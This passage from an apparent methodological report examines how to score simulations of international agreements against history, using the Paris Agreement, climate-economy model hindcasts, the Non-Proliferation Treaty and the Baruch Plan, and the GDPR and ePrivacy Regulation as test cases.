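A cleaner test would run the parties' 2009 and 2015 positions through the same version of the model and set one rule beforehand for how much remaining disagreement counts as failure. Even then, the model would not predict the changes that explain much of the difference between the two outcomes, because it would receive them as inputs. After Copenhagen, governments moved towards pledges that each country wrote for itself, and in September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents jointly committed themselves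 to an agreement.

Bueno de Mesquita's longer-range forecasts are harder to score. A year after Copenhagen, he told Scientific American in *Game Theory* that governments would probably never conclude a major treaty to reduce greenhouse gases, and that any such treaty would not work. He argued that universal treaties either ask for no change in behaviour or lack credible monitoring and sanctions. Nearly every government adopted the Paris Agreement five years later, apparently contradicting his first prediction, though he could count it as an ineffective treaty because it has no penalty for missing a target. Only his prediction that such a treaty would not work can still be proved wrong.

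In the same interview he said that he and European colleagues had applied several times for money to run his model on past agreements, including the successful Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. "We never get funded," he said. The test would have been valuable because the model had predicted failure for Copenhagen, and running it on a successful agreement could have shown whether it predicted failure everywhere.

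### What governments did after the deal

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections of warming by 2100 stood at 3 to 3.5 °C, according to a summary of UN figures in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The table gives the latest projections. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures come from its October 2026 report, as cited in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The others come from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an assessment by two research organisations.

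| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Governments meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| They also meet longer-term targets | 2.1 °C | 2.1 °C |

UNEP's report draws on Climate Action Tracker's data, so the close match between the columns is not independent confirmation. Both sources describe early progress that then stopped. According to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*, Climate Action Tracker credits international commitments with lowering projected warming by about one degree in the five years after Paris and finds almost no net progress in the five years since.

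Emissions are still rising, but more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, reaching 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). This fits Bueno de Mesquita's prediction that growth elsewhere would more than offset cuts in some countries. He expected that growth to come from China, India and Brazil, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that the United States had by far the largest increase in 2025, at 133 million tonnes.

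Projected warming is a poor measure for scoring a simulation, because it comes from a model that researchers keep revising. Routine revisions can change the projection more than the withdrawal of the United States, the world's second-largest emitter. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3 to 2.5 °C of warming if governments met their pledges, and attributed 0.1 °C of that year's improvement to changes in method. A year later the figure was 2.6 °C, partly because of the American withdrawal and partly because UNEP had revised its estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker calculates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C. Its projection for current policies rose by 0.1 °C this year, mostly because of updated data.

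Even the gap between pledges and policies can be a misleading measure of whether governments are keeping their promises. It narrowed in 2026 mainly because UNEP had removed the American pledge from the calculation and used the country's current policies instead.

American membership is easier to score. The United States left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. A forecaster who predicted each year that its status in December would be unchanged from the previous December would have been right in seven of the ten years from 2017 to 2026, but would have missed all three changes. A better rule is that Republican presidents leave as soon as the treaty allows and Democratic presidents rejoin at once. This rule fits all ten years, including the delay until 2020, because no party could give notice in the agreement's first three years and notice takes a year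 to take effect. But someone who already knew the record wrote the rule to fit three events, and the same president was responsible for both departures.

The bargaining models could not have produced any of these changes because they represent the United States as a single actor with one position on each issue, a simplification that Sprinz and colleagues acknowledge. That may be good enough for two weeks of negotiation. But the United States reversed its position three times over ten years, and a simulation of compliance would need a model of American elections to reproduce those reversals.

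### The treaty or cheaper technology

Suppose a simulation that starts in 2015 predicts that the Paris Agreement will slow the growth of emissions. Growth has slowed, but the agreement may not be the reason. Since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as expected and solar power seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Solar panels had already been getting cheaper for decades before the agreement.

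UNEP also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. This is only indirect evidence that the treaty worked, because governments might have adopted many of those policies without it. The agreement contains no rule about solar power, so any influence it had on solar must have come through national plans, investors' expectations or domestic politics.

One way to separate the causes is to run a climate-economy model four times, with and without the pledges and with and without the fall in costs. With invented numbers, projected warming might be:

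- 3.5 °C with neither;
- 3.2 °C with the pledges alone;
- 3.0 °C with cheaper technology alone;
- 2.8 °C with both.

The pledges reduce warming by 0.3 °C if technology stays expensive but by only 0.2 °C if it becomes cheap, since cheap solar power would have replaced some of the coal anyway. Both figures are correct under their own assumptions about technology costs, so an analyst has to say which one her simulation was meant to predict. The exercise also assumes that the pledges and the fall in technology costs are independent. If the pledges created demand for solar panels, and larger factories then made the panels cheaper, the treaty caused some of the fall in costs, but the four runs cannot show how much.

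Unrelated events can have the same effect as a successful treaty. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by an estimated 0.4 percent in 2026, which researchers attribute to solar and wind power and to the conflict with Iran (Axadle, *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*). A simulation that had predicted in 2015 that the Paris Agreement would make these emissions fall in 2026 would be scored as correct partly because of the war.

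### Rerunning climate-economy models

Integrated assessment models estimate how policies affect emissions and warming by combining simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. Governments rely on them for projections to 2100, and researchers have tested a few of them by hindcast.

In such a test, the modeller usually supplies the actual population and income for the years after the starting date and lets the model calculate everything else. *Model Evaluation and Hindcasting* (Chaturvedi, Kim and colleagues, 2013) did this for energy use in US buildings with GCAM, an American model, starting from 1990. This makes the test easier than forecasting, because a forecaster in 1990 would have had to guess both population and income. But it also isolates the part of the model under test, because an unforeseen recession can't explain errors in the results.

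A correct total can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model predicts that buildings will use 60 units of energy for heating and 40 for everything else, and the record shows 50 and 50. The total is right, but the model would overestimate what better insulation could save. The same can happen in the land-use test by Snyder and colleagues, which also used GCAM. If the model places too much wheat in one region, it will tend to place too little in another, and the world total will still look accurate.

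In 2025, fossil fuel emissions rose while land-use emissions fell by about half a billion tonnes, partly because there were fewer wildfires, so total emissions hardly changed. A model that predicted no change in either would have matched the total even though it was wrong about both.

The same problem affects the scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. *Variability in Historical Emissions Trends* (Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2020) compared several generations of these scenarios with actual emissions. Over three decades, global carbon dioxide emissions stayed near the middle of the projected ranges. Critics had called the scenarios too low when emissions grew quickly and too high when growth slowed, so a back-test that ended in either kind of period would have been misleading. Regional emissions differed substantially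 from the global pattern. Any scenario that got total emissions right while greatly underestimating solar power must have made at least one other error that offset the first.

The IPCC now checks scenario collections against historical data before using them. For its last assessment, it set aside scenarios whose carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry differed from the 2019 record by more than 20 percent. This check is closer to calibration than to validation, because a modeller can pass it by updating the starting year. It removes scenarios that start from inaccurate emissions but does little to test whether the rest respond correctly to a carbon tax.

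In 2026 UNEP replaced the scenarios from that assessment with new ones, which will also inform the next assessment. The old path to 1.5 °C assumed that deep cuts began in 2020. Those cuts did not happen, so the new path starts them in 2025, applies limits based on what its designers consider feasible, and accepts that warming will exceed 1.5 °C for some decades. Governments' pledges for 2035 fall short of the old path by 25 billion tonnes and of the new one by 16 billion. A simulation that predicted a shrinking gap could therefore appear accurate just because the gap was measured against a different path.

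All these tests treat policy as an input. A model that passes them may accurately predict how a carbon tax would affect emissions, but the tests provide no evidence that it can predict whether a government will adopt one.

### Simulated climate negotiators

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, which was built to connect the two halves. It divides the world into 27 regions, each with its own economy and a software agent that decides how much to invest, how much to cut emissions and how to trade with the others. The agents are reinforcement learners, not language models. They play through the century many times and gradually favour the choices that left their region better off.

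Before acting, the agents can negotiate. Under one set of rules, each region proposes to every other region an emissions cut it would make and a cut it wants in return. If the other region accepts, both must cut at least as much as they promised. The researcher can change the rules, for instance by letting regions that cut emissions put tariffs on those that don't, and see whether the climate and the economy do better.

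For a back-test, this design has a major advantage over language-model agents because its agents weren't trained on text about the Paris Agreement and can't repeat it from memory. As with any formal model, hindsight can enter only through the people who choose the rules and numbers.

The paper that introduced RICE-N fits its economies to real data but does not compare the agents' promises with the pledges that governments made in 2015. An analyst could make that comparison by starting the model in 2015 under rules like those in Paris, where each party names its own target and nobody enforces it. She could run it several hundred times and compare the spread of cuts for each region with that region's first national pledge. The pledges would need converting to a common unit, because some governments promised a percentage cut from a past year, while China promised a date for its emissions to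 peak and lower emissions per unit of output. A suitable baseline would assume that every region continues its trend from before 2015. The agents care only about their own region's welfare, so they might well promise less than governments did. Even then, the comparison would show how much of the Paris pledges self-interest, as the model defines it, can explain.

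## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test case

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them now. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this gap as a puzzle that scholars still have to explain. If a simulation starts in 1965 and ends with about nine nuclear states, how much credit it deserves depends on why so few states have the weapons, however impressive the result looks beside Kennedy's figure.

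### Right suspects, wrong dates

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts, using declassified American estimates and the published work of outside experts. The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden able to build a bomb within ten years | France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964; Israel had one by about 1967 |
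| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries able to build one within five years | France and China did, and India did later; the other nine never have |
| Defense Secretary McNamara, February 1963 | Eight new nuclear states possible within ten years | Two, China and Israel |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states possible in the 1970s | Six to eight by the end of 1979, depending on the definition |
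| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Eight more between 1975 and 1985, and up to 32 in all by 1995 | South Africa by 1985 and Pakistan soon after; eight in all in 1995 |
| US intelligence, 1966 | Only India in a position to build one in the next several years | India tested a device in 1974 |

Yusuf concludes that every country that eventually built the bomb had been on a list of suspects, but that the lists were much too long and the dates were wrong. The first claim is a little generous, because North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, is on none of the lists used for this table.

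Forecasts of when countries would get nuclear weapons were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1960 US intelligence correctly expected that China could test a device between 1962 and 1964, but two years later it judged that the test might come several years after 1963, because Soviet aid had slowed. The forecasts for Sweden were too early, since Sweden never built a bomb.

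Both errors arose because forecasters used a country's reactors, engineers and budget to estimate when it *could* build a weapon, then treated that estimate as a guide to when it would. The estimates left out how much the government wanted the bomb, which could lead it to build one sooner than predicted or never start. The National Planning Association's study, which relied on indices of technology and industry, put Belgium and Switzerland in its top group and left Israel and Pakistan out of all three groups.

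McNamara's memorandum to Kennedy shows how much a rough estimate of motive could have helped. McNamara rated China's desire for the bomb as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and that of the other five countries on his list as low or unclear. An analyst who kept only the countries rated above moderate would have been left with China and Israel, the two on the list that had the bomb ten years later, but would have missed India, which tested a device the year after that. At a press conference a month after the memorandum, Kennedy gave the large number without the ratings.

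The word "proliferation" may also have led experts to expect the number of nuclear states to rise. Pelopidas (2010), in *On Fatalism in Nuclear Proliferation Studies*, argues that the term, borrowed from biology, suggests cells that multiply by themselves and leaves out the political decision to build weapons. He cites the 1957 estimate, which he reads as predicting about ten new nuclear states within ten years, though fewer than ten had appeared after fifty.

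That reading is open to challenge because, according to Yusuf, the estimate described most of those countries as able to build a bomb in theory but unlikely to do so. It was more definite about Sweden. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) quotes it as calling Sweden "likely to produce its first weapons in about 1961". The estimate was clearly wrong about Sweden, but nobody can fairly score its claims about the longer list of other countries, because saying that a country "could" build a bomb is compatible with any outcome.

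Some of the gloomiest forecasts were warnings, which are even harder to score. Beaton predicted 32 nuclear states but allowed that arms control agreements might change that, and the NPT opened for signature two years later. If the treaty worked, his forecast may have been a fair estimate of a world without it, but if the treaty made little difference, he was wrong.

A few forecasters did well. Michael Krepon's *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) singles out two. George Quester wrote in 1973 that the NPT might yet keep most of the world from following India and Israel, and Lewis Dunn expected in 1982 that the spread of weapons would stay slow and limited. Krepon chose them in hindsight from a field in which, he says, dire forecasts were very common. With that many forecasters, a few would have been right by luck. Dunn's record is more persuasive than Quester's because he also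 made narrower predictions, such as that at least one country would probably violate a non-proliferation obligation within ten years.

### What a simulation from 1965 should have to predict

Beating Kennedy's figure is too easy a test. Two simple baselines were available on 1 January 1965, when five countries had tested a nuclear bomb. One assumes the number stays at five. The other assumes that countries keep joining at the earlier rate of one every 4.8 years, since four had followed the United States in a little over 19 years.

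| 1 January | No change | Trend | States with working weapons | With borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 1985 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 1995 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 2025 | 5 | 17 | 9 | 9 |

India is the borderline case in the first two rows. It had tested what it called a peaceful device but is not thought to have had a usable weapon. In 1995 the borderline cases are Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which still had Soviet warheads on their territory. On the strict count, the two baselines miss by the same amount in each of the first three rows. If the borderline cases are included, the trend is clearly better until 1995. By 2025 it is much worse on either count. A simulation therefore has to be quite accurate to beat both baselines in the early decades, and the analyst has to define "nuclear state" before running it.

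The count also depends on chance. In 1991, coalition forces in Iraq found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. CSIS reports that Iraq may have been less than a year from a test. The war that stopped the programme was fought over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A simulation in which Iraq never invades Kuwait and becomes a nuclear state in 1992 would lose a point for an outcome that may have been quite likely.

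Even a simulation that produced exactly nine nuclear states would not show why there are nine. The treaty may have held others back, American and Soviet security guarantees may have made it unnecessary for allies to build their own bombs, the superpowers may have pressed their allies not to build them, or few governments may ever have wanted them. Each explanation has some evidence against it.

On security guarantees, Potter describes work by Etel Solingen, who found little relation between how reliable the American guarantee to Japan seemed and Japan's interest in the bomb. Superpower commitments did not stop Israel, Pakistan or North Korea, and Egypt and Libya gave up their nuclear ambitions without such commitments. Superpower pressure looks like a better explanation for the Cold War period, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have built a formal model of it in which the United States and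 the Soviet Union collude to restrain their own allies. But CSIS points out that the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, when one of the two superpowers no longer existed. Jacques Hymans argues that few leaders have wanted what the treaty prohibits, which is hard to reconcile with the large number of countries that, according to Potter, seriously considered a weapons programme at some point.

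The analyst can better separate these explanations by scoring the simulation on when each country starts and stops trying to get the bomb. If the treaty caused countries to stop, programmes should end around the time they join or after inspections begin. If guarantees were the cause, interest should revive whenever an ally doubts its protector. Potter reports two findings that count against the treaty explanation. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities was already falling after 1960, and Solingen found that most of the nine states she studied had decided to remain non-nuclear before deciding to ratify.

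The dates of secret programmes are among the least reliable data in the field. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) criticise researchers for seldom checking whether their findings hold when programmes are assigned different start and end dates. They add that statistical studies overlook prestige and bureaucratic power, and use poor proxies for other factors. A simulation calibrated on one set of dates should at least be scored on another.

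### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

States may comply with treaties mostly when those treaties are shallow, and this concern applies to the NPT too. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who made this argument in 1996, measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

Statisticians call the underlying problem self-selection. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up almost nothing by joining the NPT and gains access to civilian nuclear technology. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar found evidence that this happened, in research that Potter considers the most careful of its kind. States that had few enemies or would have found a bomb hard to build joined sooner than states that were giving up more. A simple comparison of members with non-members will therefore make the treaty look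 effective even if it changed no government's decision about building a bomb.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. For each country in each year, they used a number of the country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by then. They then matched country-years with similar characteristics, one from a member and one from a non-member, and compared how often members and non-members pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of doing so in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members, nearly six times the 1.14 percent for members.

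Matching can account only for characteristics that researchers can observe, and governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that states with a secret interest in nuclear weapons have a 10 percent chance of pursuing them each year while other states never do. If two thirds of the non-members had that interest, but only one in nine of the members matched with them, the annual rates of pursuit would be 6.7 and 1.1 percent, almost exactly what Fuhrmann and Lupu found. That is a very large hidden difference between countries with similar observed characteristics, and their sensitivity tests also indicate that the bias would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Hidden motives are therefore more likely to exaggerate the treaty's effect than to account for all of it.

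Other studies are less favourable. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. According to Potter, Philipp Bleek found that signing the treaty did not affect whether states began a weapons programme, but that members who had begun one were less likely to finish it.

Bleek's finding fits the best-known cases fairly well. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all joined the treaty and, according to CSIS, all made covert efforts towards a weapon, so some members clearly had nuclear ambitions. Of the five, only North Korea has built a bomb, and it left the treaty three years before its first test. The treaty seems to have made it harder to finish a weapon without doing much to discourage states from starting work on one. Five countries are a small basis for that conclusion,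 though, and Israeli air strikes, not inspectors, stopped the reactors in Iraq and Syria.

Whether the analyst's simulation passes depends on how much the treaty itself restrained states. Suppose the simulation produces nine nuclear states with the treaty and twenty without it. If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right that membership restrains states strongly, the result is at least plausible. If the treaty's members were mostly governments that had no use for a bomb, the run without the treaty should also have ended with about nine, and the simulation reached the right count by attributing to the treaty restraint that had other causes. A rival simulation that produces nine with the treaty and ten without it would get the opposite verdict in each case. Both simulations match the historical record, but an official using them to judge whether a similar treaty on AI would achieve anything would reach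 opposite conclusions.

The same dispute affects scores from the Oslo–Potsdam formula described earlier. Suppose the best possible result is five nuclear states, the number in 1965, and the actual result is nine. If there would have been 25 without the treaty, its effectiveness is (9 − 25) / (5 − 25) = 0.8. With twelve it is 0.43, and with nine it is zero. People who cite Kennedy's warning as proof of the treaty's success assume there would have been 25, although that number came from counting every capable country as a future nuclear power.

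The analyst cannot use the six-to-one ratio to fill the gap either, because Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members with non-members in a world where the treaty exists. A non-member still has neighbours under inspection and suppliers who refuse to sell it certain equipment. Removing the treaty would change those conditions for everyone, and no comparison between countries can measure that change. CSIS doubts that the question can ever be settled statistically. If it is right, the honest course is to score the simulation on adoption and on the count, and to report its estimate of the treaty's effect as untested.

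### The Baruch Plan

It is easier to test predictions of whether governments will agree at all, because the NPT has a failed predecessor. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. It would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated before the controls began. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet support.

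The crisis model and the shared-interest model described earlier both produce the NPT, but they should make different predictions about the Baruch Plan. The crisis model should predict a treaty in 1946, because the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was at least as frightening as any other crisis. The shared-interest model should predict failure, because it requires leading powers that want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1946 the only country to stop was the Soviet Union, and the plan needed Soviet consent.

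The 1968 bargain was very different from the 1946 plan, which would have required the United States to give up its monopoly and the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and abandon a bomb it was already building. The NPT let both keep their arsenals and required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. It left punishment to the Security Council, where both had a veto, and any party could withdraw on three months' notice. China's 1964 test had also surprised both superpowers and, according to CSIS, led them to work together on a treaty.

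In Downs and his colleagues' terms, the Baruch Plan was deep for the two countries that mattered most, but the NPT was shallow for them. The NPT was much deeper for Sweden, which had spent years on weapons research, and for West Germany, which didn't ratify it until 1975. A simulation in which a single "international community" agrees or refuses would not show that the treaty's burden fell mainly on states that had not drafted it.

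The two episodes differ in the number of nuclear states, the depth of the obligations, the enforcement and the state of the Cold War, so comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive. "Shared interest" is easy to recognise once a treaty exists, so coders would have to rate it from papers written before June 1946 for the earlier episode and before January 1965 for the later one.

### The treaty in 2026

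Three events in the past year have reopened parts of the NPT's record, which an analyst could previously have treated as finished. Until then, the number of nuclear states hadn't changed since 2006, and only one party had ever left the treaty.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*, President Trump had declined a Russian offer to keep the treaty's central limits for another year and said he wanted a wider arrangement that included China. New START was separate from the NPT, but it was the main agreement the nuclear powers could cite as evidence that they were meeting their NPT obligation to negotiate towards disarmament. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a count of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, nine tenths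 of them American and Russian. The world had roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. A simulation that predicted disarmament would score well on the number of warheads but poorly on whether any treaty limits them.

In May 2026, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, so a forecast of "same as last time" would have been right. The reason is less clear. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over a single regional issue, Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference's president called Iran a very important reason but said that other sections of the draft had lacked consensus too. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer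 condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

Those attacks are the largest shock to the record. Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily. American and Israeli strikes that month hit the main sites, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them since, Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. A wider war began on 28 February 2026. A memorandum in June was supposed to lead to a final agreement within 60 days but did not, and the two sides still exchange strikes. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

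The agency can no longer locate 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium or rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the agency's measure, the uranium is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Members of Iran's parliament have registered bills to leave the treaty, but the foreign ministry says the government has not decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО*. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran remained a member and had not changed its nuclear doctrine. But he called a change "a legitimate question" and said that membership "did not protect our programme", according to The National's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026).

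Suppose the analyst's simulation had predicted that Iran would remain a party under regular inspection. On 1 June 2025 both parts of that prediction would have been correct. Today Iran is still a party but is no longer under regular inspection. A model of the treaty should be expected to account for air attacks like the recent ones, because Israel had already bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. CSIS counts those earlier strikes as enforcement that helped to uphold the treaty, while Araghchi cites the recent ones as a reason to doubt its value. A simulation of the NPT's durability should represent both effects.

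If Iran did leave the treaty and build a bomb, the number of nuclear states would rise only from nine to ten, so the score of a simulation tested on that number would barely change. The effect on a test of predicted withdrawals would be much larger. Suppose one model puts the chance that some party leaves at 0.5 percent a year and another puts it at 3 percent, and that withdrawals are independent of one another. Over the 56 years since 1970, the first model predicts an average of 0.28 withdrawals and the second 1.68. One withdrawal, North Korea's, favours the second model by only about 1.5 to 1. A second withdrawal would raise that to about 9 to 1.

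Because the outcome is uncertain, the analyst can make a forward test by recording now the probability that Iran will still be a party at the end of 2027. Her baseline for withdrawal will depend heavily on the reference class. One of 191 parties has left, or about half a percent. But of the six countries that the IAEA's board had found in breach of their inspection agreements before 2025 (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), one has left, or about 17 percent.

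## The GDPR as a test case

A government can refuse to join the Paris Agreement or withdraw from the NPT, but EU member states had neither option with the GDPR because an existing legislature passed it. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, adopted it in April 2016. The Council can approve a law with the votes of 55 percent of member states if they represent 65 percent of the EU's population. Austria voted against the GDPR but still had to apply it. No national parliament needed to ratify it, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that fails to apply EU law. Britain kept a version of the law after leaving the Union in 2020.

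A model of treaty bargaining leaves out nearly all of this but may still correctly predict that the GDPR is adopted. Suppose the analyst's simulation requires every government to consent, and in most runs no government dislikes the GDPR enough to block it. The simulation predicts adoption, but only because the simulated opposition happened to be mild. A model with the real voting rule predicts adoption too. The two models differ only in runs where one or two governments refuse outright. In those runs, the treaty model predicts failure, while the voting model predicts a law that also binds the governments that were outvoted. The analyst should examine these runs separately. The voting model handles them correctly, since Austria voted against the GDPR and was still bound by it.

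Adoption is also easy to predict, as the jurisdiction-only rule in GPS-Bench suggested, because most of the Commission's proposals become law sooner or later.

### The ePrivacy Regulation

In January 2017 the Commission proposed a second privacy law, the ePrivacy Regulation, to cover electronic communications and cookies, the small files that let websites recognise their visitors. It wanted the law to apply from 25 May 2018, the same day as the GDPR. Parliament settled its position in October 2017, but the Council did not settle its own until February 2021, and the two never agreed on a text. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

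This proposal went through the same institutions as the GDPR, under the same voting rule, and covered much of the same subject. A model that represents only these factors will therefore predict the same result for both and get one wrong. The weighted average of the parties' positions, which did well in earlier tests on EU laws, does not help either, because it produces a text for any proposal, including one that never passes.

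To separate the two cases, a model needs a measure of how badly governments want a law at all. In the bargaining formula described earlier, an actor with position p gains K − (x − p)² from a deal at x, where K is the value of having any deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally strong blocs stand at 20 and 80, so the compromise is 50. Each bloc gains K − 900. If K is 1,600, both gain 700 and the law passes. If K is 400, both lose 500 and prefer no law, although their positions have not changed.

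K may well have been lower for the ePrivacy Regulation. By 2017 the GDPR covered many of the same issues, and an ePrivacy directive from 2002 would stay in force if the talks failed. But an analyst who knows how both cases ended can easily choose a high K for the GDPR and a low K for the ePrivacy Regulation. To avoid this, she would have to estimate K from documents written before January 2012 for the GDPR and before January 2017 for the ePrivacy Regulation.

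When a coder records the outcome also matters. Negotiators reached a deal on the GDPR a little less than four years after the Commission proposed it. Four years after the ePrivacy proposal, a coder could have recorded only that it was still pending, and could not have recorded it as a failure until another four years had passed.

### What officials predicted in 2012

The European Commission published a forecast of the GDPR's effects with its proposal. The *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that dealing with 27 different national laws cost companies about €3 billion a year in unnecessary administration. A single law, with a single regulator for each company, would save about €2.3 billion of that. Requiring larger firms to appoint data protection officers would cost €320 million a year, leaving a net saving of almost €2 billion. The full *Impact Assessment* (2012)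 records that officials had revised every estimate of administrative burden after an internal review board commented on a draft.

The British government published a rival assessment that November. In a statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Data Protection* (2012), the government disputed the €2.3 billion figure. Hunton's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* quotes the government's view that the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits.

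This is unusually good material for a back-test. Experts from two governments looked at the same draft at about the same time, before the outcome could be known, and one group predicted a positive effect while the other predicted a negative one. Both had reasons to lean the way they did, since the Commission was defending its own proposal and the UK government wanted less regulation.

Even so, it is hard to say which forecast was right. The law that passed in 2016 differed from the 2012 draft. The draft required a data protection officer in most firms with more than 250 employees, whereas the final law bases the requirement on what an organisation does with data, so the €320 million forecast is for a rule that was never enacted. The €2.3 billion forecast assumes that, without the new law, national laws would have stayed as different as they were. It also covers only paperwork, while the British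 claim covers all costs and benefits, so both forecasts could be right.

### What researchers have measured since

Most later studies measured something other than the Commission's paperwork. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, checking every quarter which ones were still available. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) used repeated visits through a French connection during 2018 to record which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used to place advertisements, count visitors or host content. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared start-up investment in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply.

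| Study | Period | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janßen and colleagues | 2016–2019 | Earlier quarters | About a third of apps disappeared; arrivals of new apps fell by 47% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 2018 | Weeks before the GDPR applied | Sites' use of vendors fell by 15%; concentration among vendors rose by 17% |
| Jia and colleagues | 2014–2019 | Start-ups in the US | EU deals led by US investors fell by 21%; those by EU investors fell by 13%, which could be chance |

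All three sets of results point towards costs for business, but they differ on how long the effects lasted. App arrivals were still about half their old level in late 2018. Johnson and colleagues took their main figures one week after the GDPR began to apply. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6 percent fewer vendors. A simulation that predicted less tracking would therefore have been right in June 2018 and apparently wrong in December. The prediction might still have been correct in December, because the use of vendors had been growing for over a decade and might have ended the year higher without the GDPR.

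The studies also disagree about when the effects began. App arrivals started to fall in the second half of 2017, which Janßen and colleagues attribute to developers anticipating the law. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found much smaller effects on investment between the law's adoption in 2016 and its application in 2018 than afterwards, even though investors should have looked at least as far ahead as developers. One possible explanation is that the app market was already slowing for other reasons.

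The size of the fall in investment is also in dispute. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported that the 2021 study found a 36 percent drop. The 2025 study, by the same three researchers and a fourth, found a clear fall only among American investors, whose EU deals fell by 13 percent in value. Two of the four researchers had support from an organisation called Data Catalyst. An analyst could therefore find a study to support a model that predicted either a collapse or a modest shift.

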